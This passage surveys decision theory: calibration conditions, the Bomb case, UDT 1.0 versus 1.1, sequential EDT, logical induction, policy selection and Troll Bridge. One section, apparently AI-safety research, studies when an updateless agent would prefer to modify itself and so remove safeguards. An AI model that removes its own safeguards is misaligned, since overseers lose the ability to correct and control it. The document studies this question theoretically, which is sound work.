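- **Observation calibration.** Each run of the procedure goes with an observation o, and the agent's probability for any statement X must equal P(X|o). The condition requires nothing if P(o) is zero.
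- **Subjective-state calibration.** Each run goes with a complete subjective state s, and the agent's probability for X must equal the probability of X given that the process runs the procedure on s. A run counts even if it happens only in a predictor's reasoning.

Both versions assume that the agent carries nothing from one run to the next except what its observation or state contains.

### The Smoking Lesion

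In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. The agent enjoys smoking but cares much more about avoiding cancer. On the usual account, a CDT agent smokes because smoking doesn't cause cancer, and an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be a sign of the lesion.

Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that 80 percent of those with it smoke and 20 percent of those without it do. A smoker then has an 80 percent chance of having the lesion, and a non-smoker has a 20 percent chance. But if everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and a smoker's chance of having the lesion is 50 percent. If everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes, and a non-smoker's chance is 50 percent. The figures are wrong in both cases, so the problem fails both calibration conditions. The agent could suppose that the figures describe other people who choose differently, but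 then the figures are no longer evidence about the agent.

Defenders of EDT have a related argument, the tickle defence. If the lesion works by producing an urge to smoke, an agent that notices the urge already has evidence that it has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. David Lewis accepted this defence for a fully rational agent that knows itself, but he thought decision theory should also cover partly rational agents, including those that lack self-knowledge. Demski thinks this makes sense for giving advice but not for designing an agent, because a designer wouldn't build in the flaw on purpose. He accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and he would replace calibration only with guarantees about what an agent can learn.

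Calibration also creates a difficulty for EDT, because an accurate state gives probability zero to any action the agent won't take, and EDT can't condition on an action with probability zero. One remedy Demski favours is a trembling hand, which makes the agent take every action with at least some tiny probability. An ordinary EDT agent holding the money could then compare $900 with $1,000 again. But this doesn't help an agent that uses material conditionals before the money arrives. If its prior chance of dancing is 99 percent, it values dancing at about $448 and refusing at about $10.

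### Observations that a policy prevents

The two conditions give different results for the transparent boxes. Demski mostly discusses an agent looking at an empty box, which calls for the version where Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one empty. If Omega is right 99 percent of the time, the best policy is to leave the small box when the large one is empty and take both when it is full. This policy has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990, compared with $11,000 for always taking both.

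The drawback is that in one game out of a hundred, the agent sees an empty box, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. If Omega were perfect, the agent would never see an empty box, but its policy would still have to include a response to one, because that response keeps the box full.

This problem is observation-calibrated for every procedure. An agent that really sees an empty box is right to be certain that it is empty, and if the agent's policy makes this observation impossible, the condition is trivially met. But the problem isn't subjective-state-calibrated for an agent that would leave the small box, because Omega runs the procedure on a state in which the agent is certain the box is empty, and then fills the box 99 times out of 100.

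One can fix this by replacing "the box is empty" with "the box looks empty" and giving the agent an accurate probability that it is only part of Omega's prediction. Over 100 games, an agent that would leave the small box sees an empty-looking box 100 times in Omega's reasoning and once in reality. An agent that would take both sees one 100 times in Omega's reasoning and 99 times in reality. If this second agent counts these experiences equally, it should think there is about an even chance that it is deciding what Omega will put in the box. Even a CDT agent can then have reason to leave the small box, as in the work by Cooper and colleagues, if it cares about the real agent's winnings.

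Demski dislikes building a rule for counting experiences into the definition. He favours observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he says he could come to think the two conditions are equally general. If one judges procedures by their average utility, UDT gives the best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but it doesn't give one procedure that is best for all of them. A decision-point contains only the agent's current probabilities, so UDT needs a prior from somewhere else, while CDT and EDT need only the decision-point.

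### The Bomb case

A policy that gives up $1,000 in a rare case may be easy to accept. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case where the rare loss is much worse. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right box costs her $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her, predicted that she would take the right box, and therefore put the bomb in the left one. If it had predicted that she would take the left box, it would have put no bomb there. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and it wrote her a note explaining all this.

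CDT and EDT both recommend the right box, but functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the left one because, if her function returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this recommendation violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that a person who is certain of her situation and of what each action will bring her should take the action with the highest utility.

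FDT disagrees because it evaluates policies using the prior. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. The policy of taking the left box on seeing the bomb has an expected cost of D/10²⁴, while that of taking the right box costs almost exactly $100. The left box is better if D is less than 10²⁶. Someone who thinks that burning to death is worse than losing any amount of money would take the right box by this calculation too.

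MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated woman sees. A commenter on the critique pointed out that if she sees no bomb, she will take the left box. The real woman's response to a bomb then has no effect on the prediction, so UDT would also tell her to take the right box. UDT disagrees with MacAskill only if the simulated woman sees a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) rewrites the case to remove this ambiguity, making the prediction explicitly about what she would do on seeing a bomb.

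Demski replied to MacAskill that a decision problem needs a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. In Bomb's construction, almost everyone who would take the left box finds it empty. He compares MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who loses a bet at extremely favourable odds and then says the bet no longer looks rational.

Other defenders of FDT add that the scene may exist only in the predictor's reasoning. If a woman would take the left box, the predictor simulates the scene once in every game, but a real bomb appears in only one game in a trillion trillion. Almost all her experiences of seeing the bomb would therefore be simulated. If she would take the right box, about half of them would be real.

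A person looking at a bomb could sensibly object that she has better evidence for the bomb than for the predictor's extraordinary record, but doubting the record changes the numbers in the problem. If she thinks the predictor is wrong once in a thousand cases, taking the left box is the better policy only if she values avoiding the fire at less than about $100,000. Nearly everyone would then take the right box, whether or not they judged by the prior.

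MacAskill stipulates that the agent is certain of her situation. This certainty is observation-calibrated, because anyone who really sees the bomb is right that it is there. But it isn't subjective-state-calibrated if she would take the left box and her simulation sees the same thing. If she must allow that she may be the simulation, she isn't certain what her action will cause, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply.

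She might still take the right box if she cares only about herself. The commenter reasoned that if she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her, and if she is real, the left box will kill her. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter considered this a problem for applying UDT to people, who plausibly have such values. Another commenter answered that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to the left box before opening her eyes. The first replied that she could agree and still take the right box, since she had made no binding commitment.

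### Are policies and acts separate questions?

MacAskill's broader complaint is that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. He thinks CDT and EDT give a standard for right acts, while FDT is mostly about which decision procedure is best to have. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she plays better by following rules about openings and the value of her pieces than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a person can apply CDT to characters, rules and dispositions as well as to acts, which MacAskill calls global CDT. It can recommend becoming someone who cooperates or keeps promises, and still count a particular act of cooperation as a mistake.

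Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, reaches a similar view in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his example, a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and the blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who has already received one, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". Among people who face the threat, those who pay do better. People who would refuse may still do better over a lifetime, and Schwarz accepts that an engineer building an agent should take this into account. But the engineer could also build a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, and that agent would refuse without any new decision theory.

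MacAskill also questions whether the prior is the right measure. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tastes both and prefers hummus. He argues that judging by the prior would have her choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever she turns out to prefer, since her response to liking hummus affects nothing else. In this respect the example resembles the walker's umbrella rather than Bomb, so it gives no reason to reject the prior.

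The 2026 post on commitment theory accepts that there are two questions but recommends the same acts as FDT. In its view, CDT or EDT determines which acts are rational, while "commitment theory" studies how people should bind their later selves. The post advises people to commit now to doing whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Someone who has done this takes the left box out of loyalty to her past self, although the act is irrational. The post leaves open the psychological question of whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a real bomb.

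The same post argues that global CDT can't fully replace an updateless theory. In one version of counterfactual mugging, a mathematical fact replaces the coin. If an agent hears about the game only after learning this fact, no disposition it could adopt would earn anything from the outcome it now knows was impossible. Global CDT therefore gives it no reason to pay, while an updateless agent still pays.

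Demski rejects the separation. He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set some of these decisions against others. A woman who follows global CDT might train herself to take the left box, then try to undo the training when she sees the bomb. But Demski allows that an agent in counterfactual mugging could care only about how the coin really landed, and that such an agent could refuse to pay without being in conflict with itself. On this view, the dispute over Bomb is partly about the woman's values, because she has to decide how much the games in which she would have found an empty box matter to her now.

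Someone advising her also has to work out whether the predictor took the advice into account. Suppose the adviser speaks only to people who are really looking at a bomb, and the predictor considered only what they would do without advice. Then seeing both a bomb and an adviser is a new observation, and her response to it affects no other branch, so even a policy chosen using the prior would have her take the right box. But if the predictor foresaw that the adviser would tell her to take the right box and that she would listen, the advice is part of the reason the bomb is there.

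## Should an agent choose one response at a time or the whole policy?

The dispute over Bomb is about a single response, what the woman does when she sees a bomb. Counterfactual mugging is similar, since the agent has a choice only if the coin lands heads. In such problems, an updateless agent can evaluate that response using its prior probabilities and ignore the rest of its policy. It can't ignore the rest when the best response to one observation depends on how it would respond to another. Wei Dai has proposed two versions of updateless decision theory, which differ on problems of this second kind.

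### The two versions

Demski and colleagues write π* for the agent's actual policy. UDT 1.0, the version from 2009, waits for an observation o and then picks a response to it:

π*(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | π*(o) = a).

UDT 1.1, from 2010, picks everything together:

π* = the policy π with the highest E(u | π* = π).

Both calculate expected utility from the prior. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses its response to one observation and treats its responses to other observations as facts about itself that it has to guess.

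*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) presents both versions as algorithms. Each uses a function that gives the probability of every possible course of events. The function takes a single input-output pair in UDT 1.0 and a complete mapping from inputs to outputs in UDT 1.1. Neither version includes a method for calculating these probabilities, so both leave open what it means to suppose that an agent gives a particular response.

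### Wei Dai's reason for the change

Wei Dai had often described UDT 1.0 as finding the best mapping from inputs to outputs and then applying it, but its formula selects only the best output for the input received. He had assumed this would still produce good mappings, because the agent would account for the logical links between its copies. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, he gave an apparent counterexample.

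Two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2. Each must output A or B without communicating. If the outputs differ, each copy gets $10, and if they match, neither gets anything. Both copies want to maximize the total.

Suppose copy 1 assigns probability r to the other copy returning the same output. Then A and B are each worth (1 − r) × $20, so they tie. Copy 2 faces the same tie. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both return A and get nothing. Changing r doesn't help, because it changes the value of both outputs equally.

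UDT 1.1 compares four mappings, two worth $20 and two worth nothing. It also has to break a tie, but between whole mappings. Both copies break it the same way, so each carries out its own half of the same mapping. Tossing coins would have earned them $10 on average.

UDT 1.0 can also succeed if it has the right beliefs. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A, both choose correctly. But a designer who already knows the answer could build in beliefs that lead to any choice, including the worst one. A less arbitrary approach is to require that each copy be certain and correct about the other's output, and correct about what would happen if it alone chose differently. In Wei Dai's example, only the two good outcomes satisfy this, because if the outputs matched, either copy could gain by switching.

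### The two buttons

That requirement is not enough in an example from Demski and colleagues. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs on both occasions.

Let q be the probability that the agent's other self presses red, and suppose the agent treats q as independent of its own choice. Pressing red is then worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). Red is better when 5q > 10(1 − q), or q > 2/3.

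| Chance that the other self presses red | Value of red | Value of green | UDT 1.0 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $5.00 | Green |
| 2/3 | $3.33 | $3.33 | Either |
| 0.8 | $4.00 | $2.00 | Red |
| 1 | $5.00 | $0 | Red |

UDT 1.1 compares green twice at $10, red twice at $5, and two mixed policies at nothing, so it presses green.

An agent in the bottom row is certain that it will press red, and it does so both times. It is also right about what would happen if it changed only one press. Like the agent that was certain it would dance, it has accurate beliefs about itself, and these beliefs keep it at $5.

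The agent could choose green if it believed that its two selves act alike. Suppose it thinks there is a probability c that its other self will do whatever it does now, and that otherwise the other self will press red. Pressing red is worth $5 and pressing green is worth 10c dollars, so it presses green if c is above one half. The same belief doesn't help in Wei Dai's example, where the copies have to act differently. If the experimenter didn't say which occasion it was, the agent would have the same observation both times. Supposing that it pressed green would then determine both presses, and UDT 1.0 would choose green whatever it had believed before.

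### Does the difference need more than one agent?

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred form of functional decision theory also chooses whole policies. Their paper uses the simpler form because, as far as they could tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

Critics answered with problems that have the same structure but fewer agents. In the first, one person wakes up in a red room and another in a blue room, and they win $100 if they press different buttons. In the second, one person with amnesia wakes up in each room on consecutive days and has to press different buttons. In the third, she wakes up once, in one room, and a predictor works out what she would have pressed in the other. She wins if the two buttons differ. She is the only one choosing in the third problem, but she still needs a plan that covers both colours.

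In a related example, the agent sees a number, 0 or 1, and then answers 0 or 1. A predictor works out how the agent would respond to each number. The agent gains $1 if it would answer 1 on seeing 0, and loses $100 if its two responses differ. Always answering 1 is worth $1, always answering 0 is worth nothing, and the two policies whose answers differ lose $99 or $100. If a UDT 1.0 agent sees 0 and thinks there is more than a 50.5 percent chance that it would answer 0 on seeing 1, it answers 0 to avoid losing $100.

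Defenders of the footnote accepted such examples and retreated to a weaker claim, that choosing whole policies matters only if the agent's instances would need to agree on something beforehand. The transparent Newcomb problem supports them, because the best response to each observation doesn't depend on the response to the other. Whatever the agent would do in the other case, leaving the small box on seeing the large one full is better by about $979,000, and taking both on seeing the large one empty is better by at least $10.

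UDT 1.0 can still go wrong there, because it treats one response as evidence about the other. Suppose the agent is almost sure that it would leave the small box if it saw that the large one was full. Taking both boxes when the large one is empty would gain it $10 on average. But if supposing that it would do so raises its estimated chance of taking both boxes when the large one is full by even one part in 98,000, the $10 no longer seems worth it. The agent then leaves the $1,000 in the small box even when the large one is empty. UDT 1.1 chooses both responses at once, so neither can be evidence about the other. The weaker claim may be true of functional decision theory, which doesn't treat choices as evidence in this way, but it is not true of the UDT 1.0 formula.

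### Reaching an equilibrium or choosing one

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* led to a disagreement about what the change from UDT 1.0 to 1.1 accomplishes. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The two-button problem has two equilibria, red twice and green twice, and UDT 1.1 picks the better one. So one commenter saw the change as a way to select among equilibria.

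The post's author disagreed and offered a game with only one equilibrium. An experimenter tells each of two players which of two buttons to press. Both win $500 if both obey and $100 if only one does. If neither obeys, they win nothing. The author argued that UDT 1.0 can't solve even this game, because in the author's version the agent acts only on what it can prove. It looks for proofs of the form "if every copy of me that hears this instruction takes action A, the payoff is X". No such proof is available, because the payoff also depends on a copy that may have heard a different instruction. A UDT 1.1 agent looks for proofs about complete mappings from instructions to actions, and "everyone obeys" provably yields $500.

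Obeying is never worse than disobeying, because an obedient player always wins at least $100 and a disobedient one never wins more than $100. The commenter replied that obeying is better unless the agent thinks its own obedience makes the other player less likely to obey, but even then it is no worse. An agent that reasons with probabilities can therefore solve this game under UDT 1.0, and it needs UDT 1.1 only to choose among several equilibria. An agent that relies on proofs may need UDT 1.1 to reach any equilibrium.

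### The cost of choosing everything at once

UDT 1.1 gets its better results by comparing far more options. Suppose that on each of ten days an agent receives one of two signals and chooses between two actions. An observation includes the agent's memories, so there are 1,024 possible observations on the tenth day and 2,046 across all ten days. A policy assigns an action to each of these, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits. UDT 1.0 compares two actions each day, or twenty in total. If there are infinitely many possible observations, a policy may be too large to state, which is partly why Demski and colleagues prefer UDT 1.0.

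McAllister notes that an agent that has found its best policy and remembers it can look up its response to each input without calculating expected utility again. Demski and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a capable agent, which would have to do some new thinking when it encountered a situation.

### Conditioning on the next action or on the whole future

EDT faces a similar choice when an agent acts and observes in turn. Everitt and colleagues define two forms, both of which, unlike UDT, condition on everything the agent has seen so far. They differ in how the agent predicts its next observation:

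- The action-evidential form uses P(next observation | history, next action).
- The policy-evidential form uses P(next observation | history, next action, all later responses).

Their example is a parasite that makes people fond of cats and eventually makes them ill. The agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it, or it can wait. If it waits, it may meet a kitten. Petting the kitten is pleasant but is a sign of infection. At the outset, the policy-evidential agent takes into account that it would not pet a kitten. This makes infection seem less likely, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count its restraint as evidence until it has met a kitten, so it pays for the visit.

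In an example with invented numbers, half of all people are infected. An infected person has an 80 percent chance of meeting a kitten and, on meeting one, an 80 percent chance of petting it. For an uninfected person, both chances are 20 percent. Illness lowers utility by 10 units, petting a kitten raises it by 1, and paying the doctor lowers it by 3. Neither agent would pet a kitten, because that would raise its estimated chance of being infected from 50 percent to 94 percent.

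The action-evidential agent expects to meet a kitten half the time, with an expected loss of 5 when it does. It also assigns a 10 percent chance to falling ill without meeting one, which would be a loss of 10. Its expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, which is more than the loss from seeing the doctor. The policy-evidential agent first rules out every history in which it pets a kitten. The remaining histories have a total probability of 0.66, including 0.18 for those with an infection. It therefore puts its chance of infection at 27 percent and its expected loss from waiting at about 2.7, so it stays at home.

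The happy dance problem reappears here. By planning not to pet, the policy-evidential agent lowers its estimate of meeting a kitten from 50 to 24 percent, and meeting a kitten would have been bad news. If its restraint comes from its decision theory, which has nothing to do with the parasite, its chance of infection is still one half and it loses 5 by waiting. Both agents underestimate the danger, but only the policy-evidential one makes the wrong choice. Conditioning on more of the policy helps only if the agent has a sound way to suppose that it follows a given policy.

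CDT has only one sequential form. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening to fix all later actions gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening to fix only the next action, because an intervention on a later action provides no evidence about anything before it.

### Can CDT recover the best advance policy?

CDT's choices can still change if the agent is unsure where it is. Cooper and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75 percent of the time. In advance, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $251,000. The predictor can get this accuracy by tossing a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the closed box, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box.

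An agent facing the boxes could then be in any of three positions: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. If it gives each a probability of one third, taking one box gains 1/3 × $1,000,000 and loses 2/3 × $1,000 compared with taking both. The net gain is about $332,667, so CDT takes one box. On another view of how to assign these probabilities, the agent has only a one-quarter chance of being simulated, but CDT still takes one box.

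Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends. Suppose the agent takes some action with probability p, and another part of the world takes it with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Running three simulations of the agent and following the majority choice five times out of six would give the same formula, even though it looks nothing like a simulation. When F is a suitable polynomial, such a model exists and CDT permits the best advance policy. They obtain similar results when F is differentiable, by choosing beliefs that match how F changes near the agent's own policy. If F is merely continuous, they can approach the best policy through a series of approximations. If F has jumps, in some cases no reasonable beliefs about one's position work.

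CDT permits a policy if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to deviate, so it may permit worse policies as well as better ones. Consider a driver who passes two exits that look identical and can't remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If she expects always to leave, she concludes that she must be at the first exit, and that if she drove on now, she would leave at the second and get 0. So she leaves and gets 1. A UDT 1.0 driver evaluates each response to "an exit" as applying at both exits, so she drives past both and gets 2.

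The self-locating version of CDT can therefore fail to coordinate two instances that see the same thing. UDT 1.0 coordinates them in that case and can fail only when they see different things. Cooper and colleagues' main results don't cover this harder case, because their agent has a single policy that doesn't vary with what it sees, though an appendix considers several observations.

### When would an agent want to modify itself?

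An agent that foresees its own bad choices has a reason to change itself before it makes them. Everitt and colleagues describe a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem that can pay $300,000 for a contract requiring it to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The agent signs before the prediction is made, and then takes one box. If the predictor foresees this, the agent ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. An EDT agent doesn't need the contract because it would take one box anyway.

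Demski and colleagues ask when an updateless agent would not want to modify itself. Their motivation is AI safety, since safeguards are of little use if a system would prefer to remove them. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to give particular responses to other observations. Every such action has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. They describe the results as mathematical sketches, and the model covers only modifications that are certain to work.

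UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. The proof assumes fairness, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour by including from the start the responses that the modification would force. By fairness the two policies have equal utility, and the second was already among the agent's options.

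Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation chooses the whole policy, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. They want a result that obeys what they call the Vingean Principle, which they credit to Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Under this principle, the earlier agent need not be able to predict what the later one will do. UDT 1.0 fits the principle better because it chooses each response while uncertain about the others.

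But an agent using UDT 1.0 has a motive to modify itself whenever it coordinates badly. Suppose the agent with the two buttons thinks its second self has an 80 percent chance of pressing red. The most it can expect from pressing a button is $4. If it could press green and also rewire itself to press green the second time, it would get $10, so it would pay up to $6 for the rewiring. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each response in that policy is also at least as good when judged alone. The button problem violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, yet green judged alone is worse than red. Demski and colleagues' own objection to the theorem is that the agent's trust in itself comes directly from an unjustified assumption that its decisions are good.

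Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision procedure. It allows only modifications that force one other response, and it compares such a modification with ordinary actions in five steps:

1. Modifying itself is worth the same as taking the ordinary twin of that action and also giving the forced response.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of responses the agent could give to the two observations.
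3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it supposes only that its other response will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which response that is.
4. It is certain that the response from the best pair is also the one that looks best when judged alone.
5. It knows that it follows UDT 1.0 and so will give the response that looks best alone, which means that supposing this adds nothing.

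The modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. But the fourth step is an assumption about coordination, and the agent with the two buttons violates it. The best pair of choices is green twice, even though red looks better for each choice on its own.

Demski and colleagues stress a weakness in the third step. The agent's estimate of how good its response will be must be as high as if it knew which response it would give, though it needn't know. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move, and admit that this requirement comes close to breaking the Vingean Principle. The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own probabilities, since it has to estimate what its own estimates will be.

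## Can a policy depend on the results of thinking?

An agent that estimates its own future estimates is predicting the result of a calculation it hasn't finished. It could run the calculation and act on the answer, or decide beforehand how it would act on each possible answer. This is the choice between updateful and updateless reasoning, except that the information comes from the agent's own thinking instead of from observing the world.

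### Why finishing a calculation is like seeing a coin land

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program a person knows but whose output she doesn't. She may be unsure of the output because the input was determined by a coin toss she didn't see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and she hasn't worked that out herself. Thinking can tell her whether the digit is even, but not how the coin landed. The second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, though Demski and colleagues now prefer the term computational uncertainty.

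Omega can play counterfactual mugging with this digit in place of the coin, asking for the $10 if the digit is even and offering the $100 prize if it is odd. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit favours paying, as it would before a coin toss. An updateful agent refuses once it has worked out that the digit is even. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski describes thinking longer as a kind of updating, which UDT is meant to avoid.

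Similar cases arise without Omega. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant describes a person who knows no secret but still declines to answer questions, so that her silence would reveal nothing if she did know one. She does this even though it does her some social harm.

To be updateless about a calculation, the agent has to go back to what it believed before it calculated. But ordinary probability theory doesn't allow it to have been uncertain about the result. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, and "1 + 1 = 2" implies every truth of arithmetic. A perfect Bayesian is therefore as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is even, its prior already reflects that, and it would refuse to pay even if it never updated on anything.

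Logical induction assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each statement as a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents is a probability of 1/2. A slow process of deduction keeps adding proved statements, while programs called traders buy and sell shares. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if there is no quick way to predict distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" must settle near 10 cents, or a trader could profit by always buying or always selling. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recommends the method for an agent that must judge what an unfamiliar program will do before it has a proof.

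These guarantees hold only in the long run, and early prices can be almost anything. Garrabrant shows how bad they can be with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and keeps what it takes. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will do worse by taking the $10. The agent relies on the market price and takes the $5, which voids the bet. The trader loses nothing, so the same thing happens the next time. The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random so that such bets are settled.

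An agent that never updated on its calculations would have to rely on these early prices. Whether it paid in counterfactual mugging would then depend on which traders happened to start out rich.

### Choosing a policy for later beliefs

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which Demski posted in December 2017, a month after *The Happy Dance Problem*, offers a compromise. The agent has time to run a logical inductor for n steps. It first runs it for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), and uses the prices at that point to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the prices at step n and returns an action:

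π* = the policy π with the highest E(u | the agent uses π), according to the prices at step f(n);

action = π*(prices at step n).

One possible policy is to take the action that is best according to the later prices. Another is to pay Omega regardless of what those prices imply about the digit. The agent chooses between these policies before it knows the later prices, but it can still use the prices wherever its policy depends on them.

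Demski compares this to observation counterfactuals, with the later prices as the observation. In the happy dance problem, the agent had no basis for linking its policy to the money. In policy selection, the agent learns the link by facing a long series of similar problems, sometimes trying a policy at random, and seeing how each policy tends to turn out. The list of candidate policies has to grow slowly, because an agent that picks the best-looking of very many policies will tend to pick one it has overrated.

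A related proposal, UDT 2, also treats policies as programs, but the agent decides as it goes along how long to think before choosing one. Demski sees little difference in practice, since an agent using policy selection can always choose the policy of thinking longer before it settles on a strategy. He also knows of no problem where policy selection would succeed and UDT 2 would fail. The advantage of policy selection is its precise definition.

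### Agent Simulates Predictor

The main success of policy selection is on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can think for longer than the predictor. Suppose the agent can run its inductor for a million steps and the predictor can run one for only 10,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it is at least 95 percent confident that the agent will take only that box. The agent can therefore repeat the predictor's whole calculation and find out what is in the box.

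This extra ability hurts an updateful agent. Once it has worked out what the predictor did, it treats the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can't follow the agent's full calculation, but over a series of games it learns that the agent takes both boxes. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent ends up with $1,000.

Exploration doesn't help this agent. Garrabrant points out that if the predictor can't foresee the agent's random choices, its prediction is the same whichever action the agent tries. The agent then finds that taking the second box adds $1,000 in any given round, so it learns to take both.

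Now suppose the agent uses policy selection with f(n) equal to 100. After 100 steps, it chooses a policy without knowing what the predictor will do, picking at random if it is exploring. The predictor has 10,000 steps, so it can repeat the first 100, see which policy the agent chose, and respond to it. The agent has therefore seen a full box on the rounds when it chose to take one box and an empty box on the rounds when it chose to take both. Based on its beliefs after 100 steps, it expects $1,000,000 from a policy of taking one box and $1,000 from a policy of taking both. It chooses the first, and still leaves the $1,000 behind when it learns from the remaining steps that the box is full.

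With a cutoff of 95 percent, the agent can do slightly better than always taking one box by doing so with a probability just above 95 percent. The closed box is still full, and about one time in twenty the agent also collects the $1,000, for an average of roughly $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by its confidence that the agent will take one box, each percentage point of probability that the agent gives to taking both boxes costs it $10,000 and gains it $10, so it always takes one box.

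All of this depends on the order of the three numbers. If f(n) were 50,000, the agent would know the prediction before it chose a policy, and it would take both boxes again.

### Troll Bridge

Policy selection seems to fail in a problem from Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10 and wading is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10, if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", meaning only because it is exploring or because its logic is inconsistent. The troll leaves the bridge alone if the agent crosses because it thinks crossing is best.

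The trouble comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system of arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", then it can also prove S. An agent that can reason about its own program can apply the theorem as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. An agent that accepts this proof expects −10 from the bridge and 0 from the stream. It would then cross only while exploring, or if its logic were inconsistent.
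3. In both of those cases, the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent crosses, there is an explosion.
4. The agent has now shown that if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent therefore refuses to cross. It is certain that crossing would set off the explosion, so the gain from a safe crossing doesn't affect its choice, and it would refuse even if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit. An agent that uses logical induction might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

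Choosing the policy early doesn't prevent this. A small f(n) delays the discovery, but if f(n) keeps growing, the agent will eventually find the proof before it chooses its policy. If f(n) stopped growing, the agent would avoid the proof, but the beliefs it uses to choose its policy would stop improving.

Demski gives the argument in full for agents whose probabilities respect every proof, but he only sketched it for policy selection and had not checked the details. *Troll Bridge* omits the proof for logical induction. One commenter on the 2017 post doubted the argument and suggested asking what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the money were determined to cross. Demski replied that such a trader would lose everything as soon as the market accepted a proof that crossing was bad, at least if prices jump to $1 when a statement is proved. He agreed that someone should check this.

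People also disagree about whether the agent's reasoning is foolish. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* found it sane, arguing that the agent would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it should not cross. Demski answered that a chess player considering a move shouldn't start by assuming she must be mad to make it. He compares the agent to someone who gives up smoking because it would be a sign of a lesion. In both cases, and in the happy dance, the agent rejects an action because of what it would indicate rather than what it would cause. A simpler agent that learns only from rewards, without reasoning about proofs, can do better here. If it starts out optimistic about the bridge, it crosses every time and is blown up only when it explores.

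### How long should the agent think first?

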